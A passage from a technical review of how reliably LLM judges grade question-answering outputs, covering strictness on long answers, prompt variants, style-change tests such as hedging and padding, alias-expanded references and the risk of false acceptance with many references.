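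On Natural Questions, the judge rejected 6% of FiD's correct answers, 17% to 20% of those from the three systems without retrieval, and 35% of Bing Chat's. It accepted 8% of FiD's wrong answers and 12% of Bing Chat's. Its agreement with people dropped to 69.5% on Bing Chat's answers, and Bing Chat's higher share of correct answers explains none of that drop. If the judge had made errors at the same rates as on FiD's answers, it would have agreed with people on about 94% of answers in a set with Bing Chat's share of correct ones.

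Bing Chat and FiD also give different kinds of wrong answers. Wang and colleagues classed 7.6% of Bing Chat's responses as incomplete, compared with 3.0% of FiD's, whose errors were mostly inaccuracies. An incomplete answer is harder to judge than a wrong name. But about 92% of the judge's mistakes on Bing Chat were rejections of correct answers. Even if it had accepted no wrong answers, its agreement would have been only 72%.

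The remaining possibility is that Bing Chat's correct answers may have differed from the other systems', either because it got harder questions right or because it gave names and dates in forms further from the references. Containment provides a rough control for this. Of Bing Chat's correct answers, 79.8% contained a reference word for word, but the judge accepted only 64.8%, so it must have rejected at least 15% of the correct answers even though they contained a reference. For the three systems without retrieval, 76% to 78% of correct answers contained a reference, and the judge accepted 80% to 83%. The references therefore matched Bing Chat's correct answers about as well as the other systems', but the judge did much worse on Bing Chat's.

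So the way Bing Chat presented its answers probably accounts for most of the gap, though length is only part of that. When Wang and colleagues grouped the answers of all five systems by length, the judge's accuracy was 90% for answers of up to 35 tokens, 71% for 36 to 70, and 40% for those above 175, but these groups mix systems and questions. Bing Chat's answers averaged only eight tokens longer than ChatGPT's, yet agreement was almost 13 points lower.

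Formatting may explain some of the rest. Wang and colleagues removed source lists, symbols and closing questions to the user from Bing Chat's answers before grading, which damaged some of the text. In their example, "224.7 Earth days" became "224. 7 Earth days", and the answer about the greasers begins "According to , The Outsiders takes place". Different people also labelled different systems, and one annotator labelled all of Bing Chat's answers. A generous annotator would make the judge look too strict, but the second person agreed with 95.5% of the sampled labels, so this could account for only a few points.

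In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues also graded 500 answers from the chat version of Llama 2, of which people accepted only 29.7%. The judge agreed with people on 77.6% of them, a higher rate than on Bing Chat's answers, even though its F1 score of 43% implies that it accepted only about 28% of the correct ones, while containment accepted about 81%. Agreement was high because most answers were wrong and the judge rejected nearly all of those. The paper doesn't give the lengths of these answers, so the results are further evidence that the judge is strict, but not that length affects its grading.

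### Changing the prompt

The judge did not receive the human annotators' written rules, such as ignoring the explanation after a direct answer and rejecting misspellings, so some disagreement could come from the missing rules. Wang and colleagues tried four other prompts on the same answers, one of which included an instruction to consider only the answer itself and ignore background information.

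| Prompt | FiD | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Bing Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 69.5% | 82.1% |
| Ignore background | 93.9% | 82.9% | 80.8% | 79.6% | 65.7% | 80.6% |
| Verdict with a reason | 89.6% | 76.2% | 73.3% | 64.3% | 55.6% | 71.8% |
| Chain of thought | 90.2% | 84.0% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 80.4% | 85.0% |
| Four worked examples | 93.1% | 84.5% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 75.3% | 83.9% |

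Telling the judge to ignore background made it slightly better on FiD's short answers and worse on all the long answers. It may have done worse because it treated the sentence containing the answer as background, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

Chain of thought, in which the judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, raised agreement on Bing Chat's answers by 11 points and lowered it on FiD's by more than 3. The judge was still slightly below lexical matching on Bing Chat's answers (80.4% against 82.3%) but above it on GPT-4's (86.0% against 82.5%).

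A similar prompt, which asks the judge for a reason, cut agreement on Bing Chat's answers by 14 points, to 55.6%. It differs in asking for yes or no first and the reason afterwards. A language model writes from left to right, so the reason cannot influence the verdict. This explains why the prompt did not help, but not why agreement fell.

Worked examples improved the judge's grading of long answers but lowered its score by half a point on FiD's. To avoid leaking test questions, Wang and colleagues took the examples for each dataset from the other one, using answers by the same system. The prompt therefore included four graded answers in the same format as the one being graded. The improvement on long answers fits the idea that unfamiliar formatting caused some of the judge's errors on Bing Chat's answers.

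Of the five prompts tested, "ignore background" was the best for grading FiD's short answers but the second worst for grading Bing Chat's long ones.

### Kinds of mistakes

For each system, Wang and colleagues sorted 100 of the judge's mistakes in grading Natural Questions answers into six categories. The table compares these mistakes for FiD and Bing Chat.

| Category | What the judge did | FiD | Bing Chat |
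|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Rejected a correct restatement of the reference | 16% | 47% |
| Synonym | Rejected another term for the reference, such as "medical practitioner" for "physician" | 22% | 17% |
| Literal interpretation | Took the question or reference too literally | 21% | 13% |
| Overgeneralisation | Accepted a vague answer, such as "An English author" for "Jane Austen" | 17% | 6% |
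| Misleading emphasis | Accepted a wrong answer because of a correct detail in it | 7% | 6% |
| No apparent reason | Gave a verdict that the researchers could not explain | 17% | 11% |

The judge also made almost five times as many mistakes on Bing Chat as on FiD. It therefore wrongly rejected paraphrases of correct answers in about 14% of all Bing Chat's answers and 1% of FiD's.

The categories are rough. Wang and colleagues define a paraphrase as an answer without the exact reference string, and their synonym example also lacks it. These two categories make up 64% of the mistakes on Bing Chat, but at least 39% of all the mistakes on Bing Chat were correct answers that did contain a reference. Since the two figures add up to more than 100%, either the sample was slightly unrepresentative or some answers labelled as paraphrases included the reference. The definition of literal interpretation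 describes rejecting a correct answer, but in the example the judge accepts a wrong one.

Some verdicts were unrelated to answer style. One system answered that Bidhan Chandra Roy was the first chief minister of West Bengal, and the judge marked this correct although the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge relied on its own knowledge and overlooked the reference.

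### Newer judges

The EVOUNA judge is obsolete, so its error rates should not be applied to current models. Wang and colleagues could not get enough access to GPT-4 to test it as a judge in 2023. The human labels are still useful. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) regraded a sample of the answers and found a balanced error of about 11% for three newer LLM judges.

Ho and colleagues tested judges on extractive question answering, in which the answer is normally a span of text from a given passage. Eight language models answered questions from four datasets, including HotpotQA. The models reasoned before answering and often replied in sentences, so some of them received almost no credit under exact match. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, scored 7.1% on HotpotQA, but its score rose to 84.6% when the judge Qwen 2.5 72B checked the answers that had failed exact match.

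Two of the researchers labelled 1,288 answers to 161 questions, with one person per question. The average correlation with their labels was 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.65 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.40 for token F1 and 0.22 for exact match. Correlation is more informative for yes-or-no verdicts like these than for graded scores, because two sets of yes-or-no verdicts correlate perfectly only if they match on every answer.

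The judges' correlation with human judgments still varied with the system that wrote the answers. As a judge, Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.55 and 0.63 on answers from Mixtral and Mistral 7B, the two systems that matched references least often, and 0.80 to 0.88 on answers from the Gemma and Llama models. Qwen 2.5 72B's correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.95, with Mixtral again the lowest but Mistral 7B in the middle. Answer style may explain these differences, but Ho and colleagues did not control for it, and correlation also depends on the share of correct answers.

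The type of answer made a larger difference. Qwen 2.5 72B reached 0.90 on numbers and 0.86 on names, but only 0.35 on occupations, a figure based on just 72 answers. Many of the people in these questions had several jobs, and candidate answers often listed more or fewer jobs than the reference answer. For a question about the profession two people shared, the reference answer was "actor". The judge accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", but the human annotator did not. The judge also accepted "hip hop artist" for a man whose reference answer was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician". The prompt's only criterion was a match or a valid alternative, and it included no instructions for extra or missing items.

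Han and colleagues used only full responses. Four language models produced the 1,994 responses, answering questions from six sources, including HotpotQA, technical support questions and company documents. Some responses drew on supplied documents and others on the model's memory alone. Three people scored each response, and they agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.801. Five judges agreed with these people slightly more closely: Mixtral 8x22B (0.813), Gemma 3 27B (0.812), Llama 3 70B (0.811), GPT-4.5 (0.806) and Bagel 34B (0.804). Han and colleagues warn that such high agreement could mean either that a judge is more reliable than a single person or that it misses subtleties on which people reasonably differ.

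Newer or more capable models were not always better judges. Claude Sonnet 4 had a kappa of 0.77, GPT-4o 0.73 and the chat version of GPT-5 0.72, all below the older Llama 3 70B. The weakest model, with one billion parameters, performed at chance level. These results show that many judges can grade full responses about as well as people do, at least when partial credit is available. Han and colleagues do not report results by response length, so a judge with a good average could still be weak on the longest responses.

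Some benchmarks from 2026 report enough detail to separate strict from lenient errors. Zhao and colleagues had at least two people label each of 300 GPT-5.2 answers and compared the labels with the verdicts of their judge, Qwen3-32B. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) checked GPT-4o as a judge of its own answers to questions about Korean fire-safety rules, using official replies from the fire agency as references. The table gives error rates and kappas calculated from the published counts, alongside those for the 2023 judge.

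| Judge and answers | Agreement | Strict error | Lenient error | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on FiD's answers (EVOUNA) | 93.6% | 6% | 8% | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 on Bing Chat's answers (EVOUNA) | 69.5% | 35% | 12% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-32B on GPT-5.2's answers (*AMA-Bench*) | 92.7% | 7% | 7% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o on its own answers (*Beyond Case Law*) | 88.3% | 15% | 3% | 0.74 |

Qwen3-32B did about as well on GPT-5.2's open-ended answers as the 2023 judge had done on answers of a few words. GPT-4o was still noticeably strict. Chae and colleagues found that it mostly made mistakes when the reference answer was short and the candidate answer gave more specific detail. They had prompted it to judge whether the answer was correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", with no rule on extra detail. They also mention the opposite case, where the judge rejected a correct answer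 for saying too little. Both problems involve how much an answer says relative to the reference, so a long answer is not necessarily at a disadvantage if the reference is also long.

Other checks found a similar range of agreement. In *SciEGQA*, the majority vote of five judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, matched human verdicts on 184 of 200 responses (kappa 0.80). In *AuthTrace* (2026), a benchmark about collections of texts by a single author, the judge and one annotator agreed only 82% of the time on whether an answer was correct. The judge scored answers from 0 to 3, and most disagreements were over how much partial credit to give. Zhang does not report how often the *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* judge agrees with people, so the effect of that judge's detailed style rules is unknown.

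None of these checks compares short and long versions of the same answer. They also differ in their questions, references, answering systems and judges, so better judges may not be the only reason for the improvement since 2023. To isolate the effect of style, researchers have to rewrite answers without changing their content.

In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), three judges from different companies graded 610,500 answers and agreed with each other 91.8% of the time on average. Such agreement can't replace human labels, because judges also agree when they all reject the same wordy but correct answer.

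## Tests that change the style and keep the content

To measure the effect of style directly, researchers take an answer that people have marked correct or wrong, rewrite only its style, and have the same judge grade both versions. If the rewrite preserves the content, a changed verdict comes from the new style or from randomness in the judge.

Few of these tests cover question answering with references. In most of them, the judge chooses the better of two responses or scores a single response without a reference.

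### How the tests work

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* applied the method to 2,000 of the answers that Wang and colleagues collected from GPT-4 and Bing Chat. GPT-4o wrote two versions of each answer, one with a confident phrase such as "I am certain" and one with a doubtful phrase such as "I'm not sure". LLM judges then received the question, the references and one version of the answer, and replied yes or no.

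The study's main measure is the verdict switch rate, the share of answers whose verdict changes when the style changes. GPT-4o, for example, judged 844 correct answers from GPT-4 with and without a phrase of doubt. When the phrase was added, GPT-4o switched from accepting to rejecting 19.4% of the answers and from rejecting to accepting 0.4%. The switch rate is the sum of the two, 19.8%, and the rise in strict error is the difference, 19.0 points.

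Some judges also give different verdicts on the same text. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the RAND Corporation, therefore includes a test that submits identical copies of each response. A difference in verdicts can be attributed to style only if it is larger than this variation.

A rewrite can also change the content by accident, such as by turning "in the 1930s" into "around 1930". Researchers tell the rewriting model to keep every fact and then check its work, with varying care. For the hedging test, researchers read the new versions and corrected about 2% of them. In the tests by Dev and colleagues, GPT-4o mini writes the new version, Gemini 3 Pro checks that it still deserves the intended grade, and a person can accept, edit or reject it. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) regenerated rewrites whose length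 was outside a set range, but this check doesn't catch changes in meaning.

A judge that accepts every answer would get full marks on a test made only of style changes, because its verdict never changes. The tests therefore also need edits that should change the verdict. Dev and colleagues rewrite some responses so that the correct grade reverses but the topic and structure stay the same. Li and colleagues add one error to the worse of two answers, and call a judge robust only if it picks the right answer both before and after the style change.

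### Paraphrase and layout

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The judges graded single responses by a written rubric, without a reference answer. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, they decided whether a response was harmful, and on PERSUADE, they scored a school essay from 1 to 6. The three layout edits added or removed blank lines, inserted extra spaces within lines, or indented lines. The table shows the share of grades that matched the expected grade, averaged over the four judges.

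| Change to the response | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout (range of three edits) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter | 72.5% | not reported | 47.5% |
| Correct grade reversed | 50.0% | 63.3% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that judges handle new wording better than new layout. This holds on HarmBench and PERSUADE, but on FORTRESS, paraphrasing hurt the judges' performance far more than layout changes did. The PERSUADE results are also hard to attribute to style, because the judges matched the expected score on only 37.5% of the unaltered copies and did better on most of the rewritten essays. Their main difficulty was probably the six-point scale.

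The best evidence of a layout effect comes from HarmBench, where all three layout edits scored below the unaltered copies and the paraphrases did not. But most tests used only about ten responses, so one response could move a judge's figure by ten points. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the expected grade to only half of the responses whose correct grade had changed, so some of their stability under layout changes may come from giving the same verdict whatever the response says.

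### Added length

Li and colleagues had seven judges choose the better of two answers, again without a reference. GPT-4o expanded a known correct answer into a short explanation and wrote a competing answer with one planted error. It then produced two variants of each pair. In the polished variant, both answers have a more formal and authoritative tone. In the padded variant, the wrong answer is about twice as long and the correct answer is unchanged.

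On the full set of 2,092 pairs, most judges scored above 90% on most tests. The table covers the 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong.

| Judge | Right on plain and polished | Right on plain and padded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 66.4% |
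| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.9% | 10.6% |

A judge can score low here without being misled by style, because it may already have been wrong on the plain pair. The gap between the two columns is more informative. Llama 3.3 70B was right on both the plain and the polished version of 73.9% of the pairs, so it was right on at least that share of the plain ones, but it was right on both the plain and the padded version of only 32.2%. Padding the wrong answer must therefore have overturned a correct verdict on at least 41.7% of these pairs, which is 102 pairs, or about 5% of the full set. The same calculation gives at least 16% of the hard pairs for GPT-4o, and no minimum for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

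Length had a smaller effect in a test that used scores instead of choices. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges score answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks on a scale of 1 to 10, without a reference answer. Llama 3.1 8B, the judge with the most detailed results, gave the original answers an average of 5.84. Adding a few explanatory or transitional phrases raised its scores by about 0.16 points, while a length edit designed to make answers look worse lowered them by 0.60. For comparison, adding a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered them by 1.56. Human raters found that the length edits preserved the answers' quality.

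*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,236 long answers from seven language models and, without rewriting them, sorted them by length into five equal groups. ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, fell as the answers grew longer. On two sets of factual questions, Claude 3.5 as a judge gave longer answers higher scores. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 gave similar average scores at every length but seldom gave a long answer a low score, a pattern the human ratings did not show.

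The paper reports no significant length bias in LLM judges in its introduction, but its conclusion says they tend to favour longer answers. The length results fit the conclusion better, but they are weaker evidence than a rewriting test because longer answers may contain more of what the question asks for. The comparison with human ratings partly accounts for this. The human raters saw a reference answer, but the judging instructions printed in the paper do not mention one.

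In most of these tests, judges favored longer answers, including some wrong ones. In the EVOUNA experiment, however, a judge with references rejected many correct long answers. A judge that compares two responses may treat length as a sign of effort or completeness, while a judge with a short reference has to find the part of a long answer that matches it. A preference for long responses in pairwise tests is therefore not evidence that a judge with a reference will be lenient towards long answers.

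### Padding in other languages

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested padding in four languages. The judge, a compressed version of the small open-weight model Qwen 2.5 7B, chose between an original response and a copy with repeated sentences at the end. It had no reference answer. Repetition makes a response longer and worse, so choosing the padded copy is an error.

The judge chose the padded copy in 7.5% of cases in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. These percentages come from 40 judgements per language on only ten original texts, which means 3 errors in English and 10 in Hindi. The differences between languages are suggestive at best.

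The order of the two responses was a larger problem for the judge. Across all the test's edits, which also included cutting sentences and changing numbers, swapping the order changed the verdict on 33% to 37% of pairs in Hindi, English and Arabic, and on 52% in Swahili. KC presented every pair in both orders, which keeps a preference for the first position from being mistaken for a preference for length but does not remove the noise.

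### Tone

The polished pairs in Li and colleagues' test changed tone as well as wording, and most of the stronger judges still chose correctly on most of the hard pairs. Xu and colleagues found that tone had only small effects on Llama 3.1 8B's scores. Adding a few neutral, scholarly terms raised scores by about 0.17 points out of 10, and an edit in the opposite direction lowered them by 0.07. Xian and colleagues did not rewrite answers, but they found that GPT-4o tended to favour answers with rarer words when it had detailed scoring instructions. None of these judges was checking a short answer against a reference.

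### Hedging

Hedging is the one style change that a large test has examined with reference-based grading. The table gives error rates for five judges, all models from 2024, on GPT-4's answers. "Confident" and "unsure" are the versions with an added phrase. (The paper's main table appears to swap GPT-4 Turbo's figures for correct and wrong answers, so its row here follows the breakdown by dataset.)

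| Judge | Strict error, original | Strict error, confident | Strict error, unsure | Lenient error, original | Lenient error, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.2% | 5.6% | 8.2% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.4% | 22.1% | 22.6% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 8.8% | 26.3% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

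Phrases of doubt in an answer made every judge more likely to reject it, whether it was correct or wrong. This lowered Llama 3 70B's balanced error from 18.7% to 16.0%, because that judge had been too lenient before, but raised GPT-4o's from 12.6% to 18.9%.

With GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4 scores 81.0% on the original answers and 64.0% on the unsure versions, while it scores 84.4% on both under the human labels. A system that often expresses doubt would therefore score much lower than an equally accurate system that never does. The effect was weaker on Bing Chat's answers, where GPT-4o's strict error rose from 11.1% to 17.7%.

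The same phrases barely affected the accuracy of human graders. Nine people graded 100 of the answers, three per version, and their accuracy was 87.3% on the original and confident versions and 87.0% on the unsure ones. They agreed with each other less on the unsure versions (kappa 0.68, compared with 0.79 on the originals), so the phrases may have made some of them less sure of the right verdict.

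Some of the phrases of doubt do more than soften an answer. "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" and "I don't know" together make up about 21% of the phrases of doubt. An answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and then names a city could count as a refusal or as an answer, and the judges' prompt had no rule for this. Some of the rejections may therefore be defensible, but the study does not report results for each phrase.

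The researchers tried two changes to the prompt with Llama 3 70B. One warned the judge that expressions of certainty or doubt might be deceiving, and the other asked it to reason before giving a verdict. Neither helped with reference-based grading of GPT-4's correct answers. Phrases of doubt raised strict error by 3.0 points under the original prompt, 4.3 points with the warning, and 13.6 points with reasoning. Written reasoning may make a judge more likely to treat doubt as a failure to answer. The researchers state that both methods improve robustness, which fits their pairwise results better than these.

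### Whether a reference reduces style effects

In principle, a judge given a reference answer should rely less on tone or length. The hedging study allows a rough comparison because it also has a pairwise part, with 823 instructions, in which the judge had no reference and had to pick the correct one of two responses. The table shows how far accuracy fell when the correct answer expressed doubt. In the pairwise part, the wrong response had no added phrase.

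| Judge | Fall with a reference (GPT-4's correct answers) | Fall in pairwise choice without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.2 points | 30.2 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.0 points | 16.5 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.2 points | 19.3 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.2 points | 6.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 19.0 points | 5.0 points |

Three judges were less affected by doubt when they had a reference, and two were more affected. The two parts also use different questions, and a pairwise judge sees the unsure response beside one that expresses no doubt, which may make the doubt more noticeable.

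More complete references did not solve the problem either, since they list correct answers but don't specify how to grade expressions of doubt. On the original answers, GPT-4o's strict error was 1.6% on TriviaQA, whose references include many aliases, compared with 14.0% on Natural Questions. Adding phrases of doubt raised these rates to 23.3% and 29.9%.

None of these studies graded the same rewritten answers with and without the reference, which would be a better test. They also didn't run a controlled test of paraphrase, padding or layout on short factual answers with references. The evidence shows that hedging still affects some judges' grades when they have a reference, but not how much a reference reduces the effect of other style changes.

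### When a new style does not fix the grade

Judges can grade unusual-looking answers poorly for reasons other than style. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 handwritten student solutions to 14 high-school mathematics problems and converted them to text. Judges received the problem, a reference solution and a rubric with points for each step. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from an expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' solutions and on 12.8% of language models' solutions to the same problems. When a second person regraded 50 of the students' solutions, all 50 scores were less than two points from the expert's.

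Students write less neatly than language models, so style could have explained the judge's grading errors. Mao and colleagues took 72 solutions that the judge had scored at least two points above or below the expert's score, and had each one rewritten in a standard format with its logic unchanged. After the rewrite, the judge's scores for 64 of the 72 (88.9%) were still off by at least two points, and only two matched the expert's score exactly.

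A judge can also find a mistake but deduct too few points for it. One student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x*, when it equals sin 2*x*, and did the rest of the work on the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro identified the mistake but gave 11, because it awarded credit for the later steps. Cleaner formatting would not change its decision about how many points to deduct.

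Mao and colleagues classified 64 of Gemini 3 Pro's large disagreements with the experts. In 26 cases, the judge and the experts disagreed about how much to penalize a mistake, and in 20 the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The other 18 involved unusual formatting, undefined variables or skipped steps. This last group is only partly about style, because a skipped step can count as missing content if the rubric awards points for it.

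The result is compatible with the hedging study because the two tests began with different answers. The hedging study added a style feature to ordinary answers and found new grading errors, while the mathematics test began with answers that judges had already misgraded and found that most of the errors remained after the style changed. Long solutions with partial credit also give a judge more content to misjudge than a short factual answer does.

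The restyling test may not have removed all of the students' style, because a rewrite that preserves the logic also keeps its order and its skipped steps. The 72 solutions were chosen because the judge's scores were far from the expert's, so grading them again without restyling would probably have brought a few scores closer. The paper reports no such repeat for these solutions, so some of the eight that improved may not have improved because of the new style.

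## Several acceptable answers to one question

When a question has several reference answers, a candidate answer needs to match only one of them. A string-comparison metric can apply this rule easily. An LLM judge may have to check the candidate answer against a dozen references, and each additional reference gives it another chance to accept a wrong answer.

### How researchers build reference sets

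Several people answering the same question will give only some of the possible reference answers. In Natural Questions, one annotator may mark "Lenin" and another "Chairman Lenin", while nobody adds "Vladimir Ilyich Ulyanov".

*What's in a Name?* looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of facts about people, places and things, and added every alias listed there to the accepted answers. For "Sun Life Stadium", this added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Dolphins Stadium" and several other names. For TriviaQA, the paper mainly used the aliases that the dataset's creators had already taken from Wikipedia. It then rescored a system that copies its answers from Wikipedia passages, and counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched any name in the larger set.

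| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references with a known alias | 72% | 88% | 32% |
| References per question, before and after | 1.7 → 13.0 | 1.0 → 14.0 | 1.0 → 5.6 |
| Exact match, before and after | 34.9% → 36.4% | 49.9% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 19.6% |
| Newly accepted answers that people approved | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

TriviaQA gained the most from aliases because most of its answers are names. On Natural Questions, the aliases matched only about 2% of the answers that exact match had rejected. In a 2020 question answering competition, people rated nearly a third of the unmatched answers as definitely or possibly correct. The systems were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that missing aliases are only a small part of why correct answers are rejected.

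Exact match scores also depend on the source of the aliases. In another run on TriviaQA, the score rose from 49.3% to 51.8% with Freebase aliases and to 54.1% with Wikipedia aliases.

People approved 145 of the 150 newly accepted answers they checked. This check covers only names that the system gave, so it doesn't show that every added alias is acceptable. The researchers also used aliases to find extra training passages, which was less accurate. Of 50 passages per dataset that contained an alias but no original reference, 48 were correct for Natural Questions, 41 for TriviaQA and 31 for SQuAD.

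Some of the errors came from the database. For a question that asked for a city, Freebase listed "France" as an alias of "Paris". Other aliases were valid names that didn't answer the question. One question asked for the nickname of Everton football club, and the database added "Everton F. C." to the reference answer, "the people's club". A judge could catch this error by reading the question, which a string comparison doesn't use.

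Huang (2022), in *'Tis but Thy Name*, collected aliases on a larger scale from the links in Wikipedia. The text of a link often differs from the title of the linked article, so the two are possible synonyms. The largest version has about 5.8 million such pairs and as many mismatched ones, intended for training graders. Two annotators checked 50 pairs from a stricter version and found 98% of the labels correct. Without a filter that removes ordinary dictionary words used as links to named things, the figure was 91%. Half of the checked pairs were random mismatches, which are easy to label, so the error rate among the synonyms alone could be about twice the overall 2%.

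### Long alias lists and chat answers

More aliases make string matching less strict. Badshah and Sajjad found that containment accepted roughly 71% to 80% of four systems' correct answers on TriviaQA, compared with 42% to 56% on Natural Questions. The questions differ too, so aliases may not explain the whole difference.

Aliases help much less when the rule requires an exact match and the system writes in sentences. Thakur and colleagues compared four base models, trained only to continue text, with their chat versions, trained further to follow instructions. They gave every model five sample questions with short answers and also told the chat versions to answer in a few words. The table gives the scores on 400 TriviaQA questions, with the base version first.

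| System | Exact match | Containment | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.8% → 24.0% | 50.8% → 39.0% | 60.5% → 54.5% | 62.5% → 56.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.0% → 0.3% | 60.0% → 46.3% | 71.5% → 59.0% | 72.8% → 56.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.8% → 36.3% | 68.0% → 59.5% | 82.5% → 73.0% | 83.8% → 72.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5% → 20.3% | 57.3% → 44.0% | 69.8% → 56.5% | 71.8% → 60.8% |

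(One of the figures for the base version of Mistral 7B must be wrong, because an answer that matches a reference exactly also contains it.)

Human graders found the chat versions less accurate by 6 to 16 points. Exact match exaggerated the gap to 23 to 56 points, while GPT-4 Turbo's grades gave a gap of 6 to 13 points, close to the human figures. Of the two 70B versions, the chat version more often named a plausible but wrong person or thing.

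The chat version of Llama 2 13B matched a reference exactly on only one of the 400 questions, so it probably put other text around nearly every answer. Two of the strongest judges also did worst on this system. Llama 3.1 70B scored it 8.3 points above the human score and Llama 3 70B scored it 7.5 points above, while both were within 3.5 points of the human score on every other system. The paper says the best judges differ from people by up to 5 points, but its score table shows these larger differences.

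### Answers at different levels of detail

Two true answers can differ in precision, as "1960" and "July 4, 1960" do. Whether the vaguer answer should pass depends on the question and the grading rules.

The reference set can also determine by accident how precise an answer must be. Badshah and Sajjad's annotators rejected answers that left out essential information but accepted any answer that fully agreed with at least one reference. If a set contains both the year and the full date, the year alone is enough. Alias lists often contain such short forms. For the first cricketer to score 10,000 test runs, TriviaQA lists "Gavaskar" alongside "Sunil Manohar Gavaskar", so the surname alone passes.

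LLM judges often accept answers that are too vague. Thakur and colleagues labelled the errors in answers from the base version of Llama 2 7B and checked how often two judges rejected each type. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong thing but only 33.9% of under-specified ones. Llama 3 70B rejected 96.6% and 23.3%, respectively. The paper's example of an under-specified answer lists "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" among the Tudor monarchs, where the reference has "Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I".

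The human graders had a rule against under-specified answers, but the standard judge prompt printed in the paper does not include it. When the researchers added detailed guidelines to the prompt in a separate test, agreement with people rose slightly for the strongest judges and fell for the others. The test measured overall agreement, so it doesn't show how many under-specified answers the guidelines helped the judges catch.

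Other judges are too strict. Badshah and Sajjad found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B often rejected valid answers for being more or less specific than the reference.

### Credit for agreement among annotators

Visual question answering has a well-known rule that gives partial credit according to how common an answer is. The VQA benchmark, released in 2015, stores ten people's answers to each question about an image. In its simple form, the rule is:

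score = min(number of people who gave the same answer / 3, 1)

The official version calculates this score ten times, leaving out a different person each time, and takes the average. An answer earns 0.3 if one person gave it, 0.6 if two did, 0.9 if three did, and full credit if four or more did.

Suppose ten people are asked which animal is in a photograph of a young beagle. Six say "dog", three say "puppy" and one says "beagle". A system scores 1 for answering "dog", 0.9 for "puppy" and 0.3 for "beagle". All three answers are correct, but the most specific gets the least credit. The scoring rule would also give full credit to a wrong answer that four people gave.

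An LLM judge that treats the ten answers as alternative references would give full credit to all three. It would also give full credit to a careless answer from a single annotator, which the original rule scores at only 0.3. A plain list of distinct answers therefore loses the information about how many annotators gave each one.

### Three ways to use several references

A grader can compare the candidate with each reference separately and keep the best result, as exact match and token F1 do, or take a vote across the comparisons. A researcher can also put all the references into one judge prompt and ask for a single verdict.

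Keeping the best result is safe for exact match because a wrong answer almost never equals a reference. It is riskier for an LLM judge. If a judge wrongly accepts a candidate with probability e in each comparison, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in n comparisons is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a judge has a lenient error of 2% per comparison and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly accepts an answer against at least one of ten references is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 14 references, the TriviaQA average in the alias experiment, the chance is about 25%. To keep the overall rate at 2% with ten references, the judge would need a lenient error of 0.2% per comparison.

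In practice, a judge's errors are correlated across comparisons. A judge that wrongly matches a candidate answer to "Michael Jordan" will probably also match it to "Michael Jeffrey Jordan", so ten names for one person add less risk than ten different people. With ten comparisons and a 2% error rate on each, the overall error rate could range from 2%, if the judge makes the same mistakes in every comparison, to 20%, if it never makes a mistake on the same candidate twice.

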